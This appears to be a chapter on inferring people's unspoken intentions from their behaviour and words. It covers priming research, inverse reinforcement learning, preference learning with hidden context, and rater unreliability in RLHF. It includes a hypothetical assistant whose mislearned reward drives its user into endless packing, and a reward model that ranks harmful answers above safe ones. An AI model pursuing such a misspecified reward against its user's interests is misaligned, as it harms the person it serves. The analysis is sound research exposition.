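d = (average of primed group − average of control group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here was roughly four words, so a d of 0.70 means that primed people find about 2.8 more words. Harris and colleagues estimated that the original effect was about this large. Their experiments had a 93% and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, but less than a 20% chance of detecting a d of 0.20. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the original claim but only weak evidence against a small effect.

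Two experiments are too few to judge a whole field, so other researchers have combined many studies. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 351 studies of priming, in which researchers expose people to a word or image and see whether it affects what they do next. The average effect was 0.37 standard deviations, but journals tend to publish successes, and the estimate depends heavily on how one corrects for this. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) looked only at experiments that closely copied an earlier one.

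| Evidence | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, no correction | 0.37 |
| Same, if successes are twice as likely to be published | 0.27 |
| Same, if successes are 10,000 times as likely to be published | 0.14 |
| Same, by another method that assumes a severe bias towards effects in the predicted direction | 0.03 |
| Same, only studies with plans registered in advance (13 effects) | 0.02 |
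| Mac Giolla and colleagues, 18 replications with an original author on the team | 0.40 |
| Mac Giolla and colleagues, 52 replications by independent teams | 0.002 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that priming is real because most of the corrected estimates remain above zero. They discount the result for registered studies because it comes from only 13 effects, mostly in replications, and because replicators also make choices that can affect the outcome. These objections were fair for 13 effects but are harder to sustain against 52 independent replications, none of which found a significant effect in the original direction. Twelve of the 18 replications that involved an original author did find one. Those authors may know how to create the right conditions, but until they can describe the conditions well enough for others to reproduce them, the independent results are the better guide.

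Studies in workplaces have similar problems. In one, employees of a fund-raising call centre raised nearly 30% more money when they had seen a photograph of a woman winning a race. A 2021 meta-analysis by Chen and colleagues put the average effect in such field studies at 0.68. Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, note that this is twice the average effect of 0.34 for setting people an explicit goal. It would be surprising if a photograph worked better than telling employees what to aim for. After correcting the selection of studies, Shanks and Vadillo found signs of publication bias and samples that were too small. Defenders replied in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* that the overall effect was still 0.44 after they added three laboratory experiments. But adding three experiments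 does little to show what unpublished studies found.

Dai and colleagues also report a result similar to the devaluation test. If a prime works by activating a goal, it should stop working when people no longer value the goal. When experimenters lowered the value of a behaviour, the effect of priming it fell from 0.38 to −0.45, which fits this prediction. But raising the value made almost no difference, and very few of the studies had changed the value at all.

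Psychologists have replicated some kinds of priming many times, such as people recognising "nurse" faster after reading "doctor". Cues that people notice can also influence what they do. But there is no reliable evidence that a few words in a puzzle can make people pursue a goal without knowing it. Most of the studies could not have shown this anyway. According to Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a critique on a researcher's blog, about 84% of the effects in the meta-analysis came from primes that people could see, and only 38% came from studies that carefully questioned people afterwards about what they had noticed.

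The failure of goal priming is not evidence against goals that people cannot report. If the speaker's dislike of gambling goes back to his childhood, it does not depend on a word he read five minutes ago. Even if priming had worked, the goal "perform well" would have been too coarse to settle whether to find as many words as possible or to avoid circling a wrong one.

### Finishing what an adult could not

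Observers often agree about what a person is trying to do, even when the person fails and doesn't explain. In 1995 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff reported an experiment in which 18-month-old infants watched an adult try to pull apart a toy dumbbell, but her hands slipped off the end each time. When the infants got the toy, they tended to pull it apart, although they had never seen anyone do it. Infants were much less likely to do so after watching a mechanical device make similar movements.

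Later studies suggest that children use this kind of understanding to decide what to copy. In a task described in *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, the experimenter flaps the lid of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!" A child passes by pressing the button without flapping the lid. In *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn*, 16-month-olds watched an adult use a rake to retrieve a toy car. Some of them first saw her reach towards the car and say "I can't get it". *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions* reports that infants who first saw what she was trying to do were more likely to learn to use the rake.

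However, the infants may not be attributing an intention. An infant could think that the adult wants the dumbbell in two pieces without thinking that she plans to separate it herself. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children* discusses this objection. It found that children with and without autism were equally good at finishing an adult's failed acts, and it argues that a child who finishes such an act must have understood the intention because, as Searle pointed out, only an action can satisfy an intention. This argument is not convincing, because a child who saw only that the adult wanted two pieces could also help by pulling the dumbbell apart.

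It may matter little to a developer which of these the infants understood, since they could work out what to do with the toy from either. It matters more that the adult in Meltzoff's experiment was acting. She intended her hands to slip and could have said so if asked. The infants' agreement therefore shows that her behaviour clearly suggested a particular goal, but not that she had that goal, or any goal she could not report.

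People may also agree on an action's immediate goal but disagree on its purpose. In *Intention Understanding in Autism*, Boria, Fabbri-Destro and colleagues (2009) asked children what a person in a picture was doing with an object and why. Anyone can see that a person is grasping a cup, but she may want to drink from it or put it away. Her grip and the objects around the cup can help an observer tell which, but not whether she would mind a different cup.

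If the man who wanted the children to learn a game came in and swept the dice off the table, everyone in the room would agree that he wanted the gambling to stop. They might well disagree about whether he would let the children keep playing for matchsticks instead of money.

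## Can an unspoken goal be recovered from a person's choices?

If the people who saw the man sweep the dice off the table kept watching him, his other choices might show whether he would mind the children playing for matchsticks. Psychologists have found some encouraging evidence for this approach. They turned experts' judgements into formulas, and the formulas were usually more accurate than the experts.

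### Models of judges

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each clinician had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Hospitals had already diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings. For each clinician, he built a linear model, which multiplies each of the 11 scores by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that best predicted the clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses.

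The clinicians' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for their models' predictions. The model was more accurate than the clinician it was based on for 25 of the 29 clinicians (86%). When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

His explanation is that clinicians get bored, tired and distracted, so they may rate the same profile differently on different days. A model applies the same weights every time. Apart from a small term for skill that a weighted sum cannot capture,

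accuracy of the clinician = G × R_e × R_s

accuracy of the model = G × R_e

Here R_e is the accuracy of the best possible weights (0.46), G is the agreement between the clinician's model and the best one (0.68), and R_s is how closely the clinician's ratings follow his own model (0.77). The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Inconsistency lowers the clinician's own accuracy to 0.24, and skill that his model doesn't capture raises it to 0.28. Goldberg also averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient. These averages correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of them correlated only 0.33, as one would expect if averaging had already removed most of the noise.

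Later studies mostly agree, though the advantage is small. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 judgement tasks. Models were more accurate than people in 42 of the tasks, and their correlation with the right answer was 0.07 higher on average. For experts the gain was only 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10), so the models may have no real advantage over experts.

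Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, points out that a second comparison, between the model of the judge and linear models in general, is needed before concluding that the model extracted a steady policy from each clinician's unsteady ratings. In his data on graduate students, weighting three admissions measures equally gave a correlation of 0.48 with later faculty ratings. The correlation for the admissions committee was 0.19, although that figure covers only 23 of the 111 students. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, had already reported that models with random weights outperformed real judges. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, found the same for hiring decisions in three datasets, as long as the random weights stayed the same for every candidate.

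So a model can be more accurate than the judge it imitates without recovering the weights he uses. The correlation of 0.77 between the clinicians' ratings and their models is better evidence of a consistent policy. But several sets of weights may rank patients in much the same order, so a model that predicts a clinician's ratings well may still weight the scores differently than he does.

Goldberg also knew that the clinicians' goal was to diagnose patients correctly. If a clinician consistently misread one scale, the model of that clinician would repeat the mistake, but the patients' actual diagnoses could expose it. When the goal is unspoken, there is nothing equivalent to check against, so an odd weight in the model may be a mistake or part of what the person wants.

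### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This requires an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. Some algorithms assume that the person always chooses the action that best serves her goal. Others assume that she is noisily rational, meaning that she makes mistakes but makes serious ones less often.

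Even if the assumption is true and the observer has unlimited data, many reward functions may fit the data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how ambiguous the reward remains under various kinds of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They describe a reward as R(s, a, s′), a number that depends on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. Rewards that arrive later count for less, by a factor γ per step. They then ask which transformations of the reward leave the data unchanged.

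The simplest is scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Another is potential shaping, which gives each state a number Φ and changes the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 5 in the garden and 0 in the house, and γ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. The new reward adds 5 when the children go out and subtracts 5 when they come in. A round trip adds nothing, so the change gives nobody a reason to act differently.

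A third transformation redistributes reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. When two children play snakes and ladders, each wins half the time. If their father often suggests the game, he may value a win by the younger child at 10 and a win by the older at 0, or the other way round. The expected reward is 5 either way, so his choices will be the same.

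Masking changes the rewards for events that cannot happen or that the person can never reach. An optimality-preserving transformation may change the rewards in any way that keeps the same actions best in every state. This allows the most freedom, because it need not preserve how much better the best action is than the others.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Every best action in every state | Any optimality-preserving transformation |
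| A noisily rational person's choices in every state | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with the same Φ for all starting states, and rewards for unreachable events |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible events |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Scaling, rewards for impossible events and, in some environments, other changes that preserve zero and the order of rewards |

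Comparing fragments leaves so little ambiguity about the reward partly because a rater can compare an event with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens. This fixes the reward's zero point, which ordinary comparisons between two outputs cannot do. A rater who sometimes makes mistakes also reveals more than one who never does. If she picks the better option 88% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the difference between the two rewards, but if she always picks it, her choices show only that it is better. The formula gives the correct difference only if her mistakes follow it.

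The remaining ambiguity about the goal is often harmless. If a system will act in the same environment it learned in, nearly any of these kinds of data is enough for it to find the best behaviour. The exception is error-free comparisons, which aren't enough when actions have uncertain results, because they don't show how much better one result is than another.

But a person's choices may not show the system what to do in a different environment. Suppose the father's assistant is considering chess, which the older child wins nine times out of ten. Chess has an expected reward of 1 if the father wants the younger child to win and 9 if he wants the older child to win. His fondness for snakes and ladders does not help the assistant decide. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can give an action any expected reward wherever the chances of its results have changed. Observing the person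 in several environments reduces the problem, so the assistant could watch what the father suggests when the odds are uneven.

### Rational, anti-rational or indifferent?

A deeper ambiguity arises when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is, and observing her in more environments does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. They suppose that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so he has nothing more to learn from watching her. He only has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce this behaviour.

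Suppose a man always chooses chess over dice. He may prefer chess and be good at getting what he wants. He may prefer dice and reliably do the opposite of what would satisfy him. Or he may want nothing and have a planner that makes him choose chess whatever his reward function is. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation. Any reward function fits his choices, because some planner would always produce those choices from it.

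Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward gives the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. They then construct three absurd pairs that are almost as simple as that:

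- An indifferent planner ignores the reward and produces the behaviour directly. The reward is always zero.
- A greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the previous one with a minus sign.

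Each of these descriptions needs only a few lines of code beyond a program for the behaviour. A sensible description of the person needs more, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would include such details for every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the behaviour doesn't determine these details, since people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what is rational. They call this part of their argument a conjecture.

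The result about opposite goals does not depend on the conjecture. If a sensible planner and reward R produce the behaviour, so do the reversed planner and −R. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens the program, so a preference for simpler programs cannot distinguish what a person wants from what she most wants to avoid. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not help.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in some language the sensible description is the shortest, but whoever designed that language would have built the answer into it. Lewis's preference for natural rules counts against quus, but it does not help here because a minus sign is not an arbitrary exception.

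### Assumptions that somebody has to supply

People nevertheless work out what others want every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as rational and which goals are likely. Nobody can derive these assumptions from behaviour alone. The infants who pulled the dumbbell apart, for example, seem to have assumed that an adult whose hands keep slipping is failing at something.

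Assuming that people are noisily rational rules out the anti-rational and indifferent descriptions of the man who chooses chess. But the assumption is too strong, because it treats every systematic mistake as a desire. If someone does all his Christmas shopping on the last afternoon every year, an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality may infer that he likes crowds. Some researchers have instead included particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred a person's biases and preferences together. This can work well if they have chosen the right biases, but someone still has to decide whether putting off the shopping is a bias or a preference.

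The developer has to make these decisions, even if only by picking a standard algorithm. She can ask the person for help, but the answers are also behaviour that she has to interpret. When the speaker says "I didn't mean that sort of game," this is evidence about his intention only if we assume that he is sincere and knows roughly what he meant. That assumption is reasonable, and more useful than anything she could get from appealing to simplicity.

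Evidence about how a person reaches a decision might also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he is betting as if his were stronger, and she calls. She may want to win the money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be judging by his confidence. If her mind ran on a program, we could check whether it estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when that chance was high or low. But we would first have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represented her chance of winning. In practice it would be easier to see what she does when she knows Bob's cards, though interpreting that also takes assumptions about how she behaves.

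### Two purposes behind one set of choices

Even if a woman is known to be perfectly rational, her choices may still mislead a developer if she has different purposes on different days. Suppose that on 55% of days she wants the children to be quiet, and ranks chess first, catch second and football last. On the other 45% she wants them to get some fresh air, and ranks catch first, football second because it ruins the flower beds, and chess last. A system records which of two games she picks each time, but not why.

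| How often she picks | over chess | over catch | over football | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Catch | 0.45 | – | 1 | 0.725 |
| Football | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.225 |

She picks chess over each of the other games more than half the time. But if the system fits one Bradley-Terry score to each game, and every pair comes up equally often, catch gets the highest score. With chess set at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for catch and −0.99 for football. The system therefore predicts that she will pick chess over catch 37% of the time, although she does so 55% of the time.

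The best fit has to match each game's average win rate. If the scores predicted too few wins for catch, raising its score would improve the fit. Chess's predicted win rates, 0.37 against catch and 0.73 against football, average 0.55, as in the data. A higher score always means a higher average, so the scores rank the games by average win rate. Voting theorists call this way of ranking the Borda count, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that preference learning follows this rule whenever the data omit something that affects people's choices, which they call hidden context. Hidden context may be a person's purpose, her mood or, when many people give feedback, which of them is answering.

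Catch may be the right answer. Suppose the woman would score chess, catch and football at 10, 9 and 0 on quiet days and at 0, 10 and 5 on fresh-air days. Catch then averages 9.45 and chess 5.5. But if her scores were 10, 1 and 0 on quiet days and 8, 10 and 9 on fresh-air days, chess would average 9.1 and catch 5.05. Her choices would be the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of people's average scores from comparisons with hidden context. They also show that the usual method gets the order right if the hidden influences act as random noise of the same kind on every option. Boredom and tiredness might act this way, but a change of purpose does not, because it favours some games over others.

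Their experiment used comparisons published by Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in half of them and the less harmful answer in the other half. The researchers trained a reward model on all the comparisons, without labels showing which question the raters had answered. On prompts designed to trick an AI system, it scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements. The researchers then trained models to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The ranges were wider, relative to the differences between answers, when the two kinds of judgement were mixed. Using the low end of the range reduced the 25% rate to 13%, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness. A developer can therefore treat a wide range as a sign that a purpose may be missing from her data,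 though she still has to find out what it is.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what voting theory says about such rules. Mathematicians had found the link between fitted scores and average win rates long before language models existed. Many developers now take a majority vote on each comparison before training, which changes the rule so that an option's rank depends on how many head-to-head contests it wins. If a developer did this with the woman's choices, chess would win both its contests and come first. This preprocessing step can therefore change which game the system recommends.

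The Borda count also depends on which options are on the list. Without football, chess comes first with 55%. Chess also comes first if the list contains nine almost identical versions of catch, among which she has no preference. Each version then averages 0.545, just below the 0.55 for chess. Halpern and colleagues note that language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this can easily happen in practice. Further training can also magnify a small difference in scores. The standard method multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(β × reward), where β sets how strongly the reward affects the probabilities. If β is 10 and the original system was equally likely to suggest chess and catch, the trained one will suggest catch about 200 times as often.

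All these rules are designed to find one ranking, but the woman has two. Her intention is definite on any given day, and a system could identify it every time by asking whether she wanted quiet or fresh air.

### When means look like ends

People also choose things for their consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes their taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

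The same ambiguity arises when raters compare short clips of behaviour. A rater may prefer a clip because of what happens in it or because it ends in a promising position. The usual method assumes that only the rewards within the clips matter. Marklund and colleagues examine the case where each clip is a single step from the same starting point and raters also consider what comes next. They show that the method then learns the *value* of each state, which is the future reward expected from it, and treats that value as the reward itself.

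A system that learns to value a step towards a goal for its own sake can do harm, even though giving it credit for progress might seem harmless or helpful. Consider a man who loves the seaside and hates packing. A day at the seaside is worth 20 to him, a day of packing is worth −1, and an ordinary day is worth 0. He waits about 100 ordinary days for each chance to travel, and has to spend a day packing before he goes. Going whenever he can gives him 19 every 102 days, or about 0.19 a day. Suppose his assistant has seen him choose to pack and has learned, wrongly, that packing is worth 1. By those values, travelling gives 21 every 102 days, or about 0.21 a day, while packing every day gives 1 a day. The assistant therefore has him pack forever, which is actually worth −1 a day to him, the worst possible result.

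Potential shaping would not cause this mistake, because it adds reward when the person reaches a promising state, subtracts it when they leave, and adds almost nothing while they stay. The assistant's reward, by contrast, adds new credit for every day of packing.

Marklund and colleagues prove that in an environment like this one, mixing even a little value into the reward can produce the worst outcome if the final goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They expect similar failures wherever people can rarely repeat what they enjoy but can easily repeat an unpleasant step towards it. They have not proved this for realistic environments, where the learned reward is unlikely to be the exact mixture their theorem assumes.

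Alice's assistant could find out what she wants by borrowing an idea from the devaluation experiments and breaking the link between the means and the end. It could offer her ice cream that she believes is as healthy as vegetables. If she takes it, she was probably eating vegetables for her health, and if she still chooses vegetables, she probably likes them. More choices between ordinary ice cream and vegetables would not show which explanation is right.

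## Does putting an intention into words report it or change it?

Alice's assistant could also ask her why she chose the vegetables. If she already had a reason, her answer may report it. But perhaps she has never separated taste from health, and says "for my health" because the question seems to need an answer. If she then starts refusing vegetables fried in butter, her answer has helped create the intention it appeared to describe.

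When people are asked what they intend, their answer may report an intention they already had. It may also partly make itself true, as when a chairwoman closes a meeting by saying that it is closed. A developer who accepts the first view will treat conflicting answers as errors and try to average them out. If the second view is right, there may have been nothing for the answers to be wrong about, and whoever chose the question shares responsibility for the result.

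### Wright on a person's best opinion

If a woman says she intends to go shopping, it would be odd to ask her how she can tell. Wright (2000), in *Self-Knowledge*, asks why people can say what they hope or intend without evidence, and why others ordinarily accept it. He rejects the obvious explanation that each person looks inward and sees what nobody else can see, partly because whether someone has an intention also depends on what they go on to do. Boghossian (2012), in *Blind Rule-Following*, gives the example of Doron, who says he wants to play chess. We believe him, but we withdraw that belief if he turns out not to understand the rules.

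Wright proposed instead that a person's own judgement about her intention, made under good conditions, helps to determine what the intention is. He states the connection like this:

If conditions C hold, then S intends to do A if and only if S judges that she intends to do A.

Hossein Khani, in *Intention, Judgement-Dependence and Self-Deception*, lists the conditions: a person must have the necessary concepts, attend to the question of what she intends, and not be deceiving herself about it.

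Someone who prefers the thermometer picture can accept this formula too, since a perfect thermometer reads 20 degrees if and only if the room is at 20 degrees. Wright adds a claim about which side depends on the other. Whether a hat is fashionable depends on what certain people think of it, but whether it is round does not. To show that intentions are more like fashion, he sets four requirements:

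- We can know that the formula is true by reflecting on what an intention is, without studying anyone's behaviour.
- The conditions say more than "whatever it takes for S to be right".
- The conditions do not assume any facts about what S intends.
- The best explanation of all this is that her judgement determines her intention.

*Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and & self-knowledge* (2004), a set of lecture notes, explains why shapes fail such a test. To judge that something is pear-shaped, a person has to look at it from several sides, so the conditions must require that the object keep its shape while she looks. This requirement presupposes that the object has a shape regardless of what she thinks.

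Wright uses "self-deception" so broadly that requiring a person not to be deceiving herself about her intentions comes close to requiring "whatever it takes" for her judgement to be right. He therefore replaces this requirement with a presumption that she is not deceiving herself unless we have evidence that she is. Her judgement then settles what she intends, but other evidence can overturn it. If she says she intends to go to the cinema but has bought a ticket to the zoo, we may begin to doubt her.

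### Objections from Johnston, Boghossian and Miller

The philosopher Mark Johnston objected to Wright's view that we often explain why a person believes she intends something by saying that she does intend it. If her belief is what gives her the intention, this explanation seems to become "She believes it because she is attentive and believes it", which explains nothing. Johnston assumes that if reflection alone shows two claims to be equivalent, either can replace the other in an explanation. A defender of Wright could deny that, but the objection still shows how naturally we speak of intentions as coming before our beliefs about them.

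Boghossian objects that judgements have content too. When S judges that she intends to go shopping, something must give that judgement its content. If that is a further judgement of hers, we need a third to fix the content of the second, and so on. If it is something else, some mental content does not depend on judgement, and Wright has to explain the exception. Boghossian grants that this does not decisively refute views like Wright's. A developer could also accept the exception, because she only needs to know about intentions. She can take it for granted that people's judgements have content and ask whether those judgements help to fix what they intend. According to the lecture notes, it would be odd if belief were the only exception among mental states, but that would not show that Wright's view is false.

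In *Replies Part II*, Wright (2012) says that Boghossian's objection moved him towards another version, based on Donald Davidson's idea of an ideal interpreter. On this version, the facts about S's mind are whatever an interpreter with all the evidence would conclude. The interpreter has to make sense of everything S says and does, while contradicting her as little as possible and attributing to her few states that she does not acknowledge. Because the interpretation is made as a whole, no judgement needs an earlier one to give it content. In a footnote, though, Wright wonders whether he has merely replaced dependence on S's attitudes with dependence on the interpreter's.

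Alexander Miller raised a related objection in 2007. If a person's judgement about her intention counts only when it fits her behaviour and makes sense to others, then what she intends depends partly on that fit, which is independent of her judgement. Hossein Khani replies that Wright never needed this requirement, because someone who deceived herself about everything would not count as having intentions at all, and self-deception about one intention is a local failure that the theory need not explain. This may answer the objection, but a developer who wants to know whether a particular person is wrong about a particular intention still has to compare what people say with what they do.

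### How far a person's authority reaches

Wright does not think people have this authority over everything they say about themselves. He quotes the scene in Jane Austen's *Emma* in which Emma learns that her friend Harriet loves Mr Knightley and has some hope that he loves her too. Emma wonders why this upsets her so much, and after a few minutes realises that he must marry no one but herself. She inferred this from her own reaction, so she could be mistaken, and it would have been natural for her to say that she did not know what she wanted.

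If the cook tastes her soup and concludes that she wants more lemon, she is in Emma's position. She has more authority when she says that she wants it to taste like her grandmother's. If Wright is correct, her judgement that she wants this helps make it her intention, but she can find out which soup would fulfil it only by tasting.

The protest "I didn't mean that sort of game" raises a different problem because it is about an intention the speaker had earlier. Dorit Bar-On objected that Wright cannot distinguish direct statements of a present state of mind from statements about the past or statements based on evidence. Wright accepted that he needed to explain which statements carry authority and had not yet done so. His theory therefore supports statements like "I intend" better than statements like "I meant all along", which a developer usually needs when interpreting an existing order.

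The interpreter's reluctance to attribute unacknowledged states also counts against intentions that people cannot put into words. Yet Boghossian points out that people seem to regulate their moral conduct by rules they cannot state precisely, and one could say that they tacitly intend to follow those rules. He thinks nobody has yet worked out this idea satisfactorily, but that it is not clearly hopeless.

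### Taylor on finding the right words

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor made a different claim in his 1977 essay *What Is Human Agency?* What people find important often begins as a confused sense that something matters, and putting this into words, he wrote, "does not leave its object unchanged".

Suppose the teacher asks the speaker what was wrong with the dice. He first says that he doesn't want the children to lose money. That answer doesn't satisfy him, and after some thought he says that he doesn't want them to hope to get something for nothing. The next week he objects to the school raffle, which had never bothered him before. The new description has made his dislike of gambling clearer and broader.

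Taylor still thinks some descriptions of a person's concerns are truer than others. A description can be shallow or self-deluding, and someone can struggle for years to find a better one. In his view, putting a concern into words both describes something the person already cared about and changes it. It is hard to say what makes one description more faithful than another if each changes what it describes. But experiments can at least test whether finding words changes a person's later judgements.

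### Jams, bets and photographs

In a 1991 study, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler gave 49 students five strawberry jams that experts at *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while others wrote about something unrelated. The ratings of the students who gave reasons had an average correlation of only 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for the other students. Wilson and Schooler concluded that the students who gave reasons had focused on features that were easy to put into words, even though these had little to do with how much they liked the jam.

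The students who gave reasons judged worse only if the experts were right, and people can reasonably like different jams than experts do. A later experiment by Wilson and colleagues avoids this problem. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first written down their reasons were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. It seems that they already had tastes and that giving reasons led them away from those tastes. People who chose between homes in the experiments by Morris and colleagues were much better at reporting how much each feature mattered to their choices, perhaps because size and traffic are easier to name than what makes a jam good.

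The form of a question can matter even when nobody asks for reasons. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets like these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

Many people chose the safer of two bets but then set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. A reward model trained on their choices would score the safer bet higher, while one trained on their prices would score the riskier bet higher.

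They may still have had a preference. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced most such reversals to people overpricing the riskier bet, probably because a question about money draws attention to the size of the prize. If so, people's choices are better evidence of what they want than the prices they gave.

Research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice, offers stronger support for the second view. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. They then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. One said he had chosen the woman in the photograph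 because he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

Hall and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on political opinions. During a Swedish election campaign, they secretly altered people's survey answers to place them in the opposite camp, then asked them to explain the altered answers. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes, and afterwards 48% were willing to consider switching between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. Wu (2026) notes in *Aligning to Illusions* that people also carried switched preferences for faces into later choices. In a 2018 study, altered political attitudes lasted up to a week. The participants seem to have come to hold a view partly by defending it, although the researchers first had to deceive them.

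### Raters who decide as they go

People who rate AI outputs often have to judge things they have never thought about. Wu tried the switching trick on 50 of them, recruited online. Each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained ten of the choices. For four of those ten, Wu showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to point out the switch 91% of the time, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none of the four. One participant had chosen a response that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

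The result is more worrying for raters' explanations than for the labels used in training, although Wu presents it as a threat to the labels. In ordinary rating work, nobody switches the responses, and the system records the choice before asking for an explanation. But a developer who turned the explanations into a rubric might be collecting criteria that raters had made up afterwards. Since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switches, some may have kept quiet because they thought the website was faulty. A few explanations described the response the person had really chosen, so the original preference had not always disappeared.

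Wu also reversed some of the labels in a training set to see how much harm unreliable answers could do. Reversing 10% at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing the 30% of comparisons in which the two responses had the closest scores left the model able to learn almost nothing. Raters are presumably most likely to make up their minds on the spot in those comparisons.

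In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers in existing data. One rater had scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another had scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues think the first rater had no real preference, while the second constructed one each time, depending on whether the answer seemed balanced or evasive. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were. Their scores for requests that meant the same thing differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

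These examples do not show how common each kind of answer is. Ghafouri and colleagues classified only 44 cases of repeated ratings, and they had selected all 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points.

The criteria can change as well as the scores. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners using a tool that helped them write criteria for a model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add criteria and reinterpret old ones. The researchers called this criteria drift, and found that some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs a person had seen. A parent grading suggested games might add "quick to set up" after reading about one that takes an hour to prepare. He may have wanted this all along or decided it on the spot.

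Developers have since begun to build such revision into training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rezaei and colleagues add criteria to a rubric during training by comparing the model's current responses with those of a reference model. This can catch faults that nobody foresaw, but the rubric's author might not accept the new criteria.

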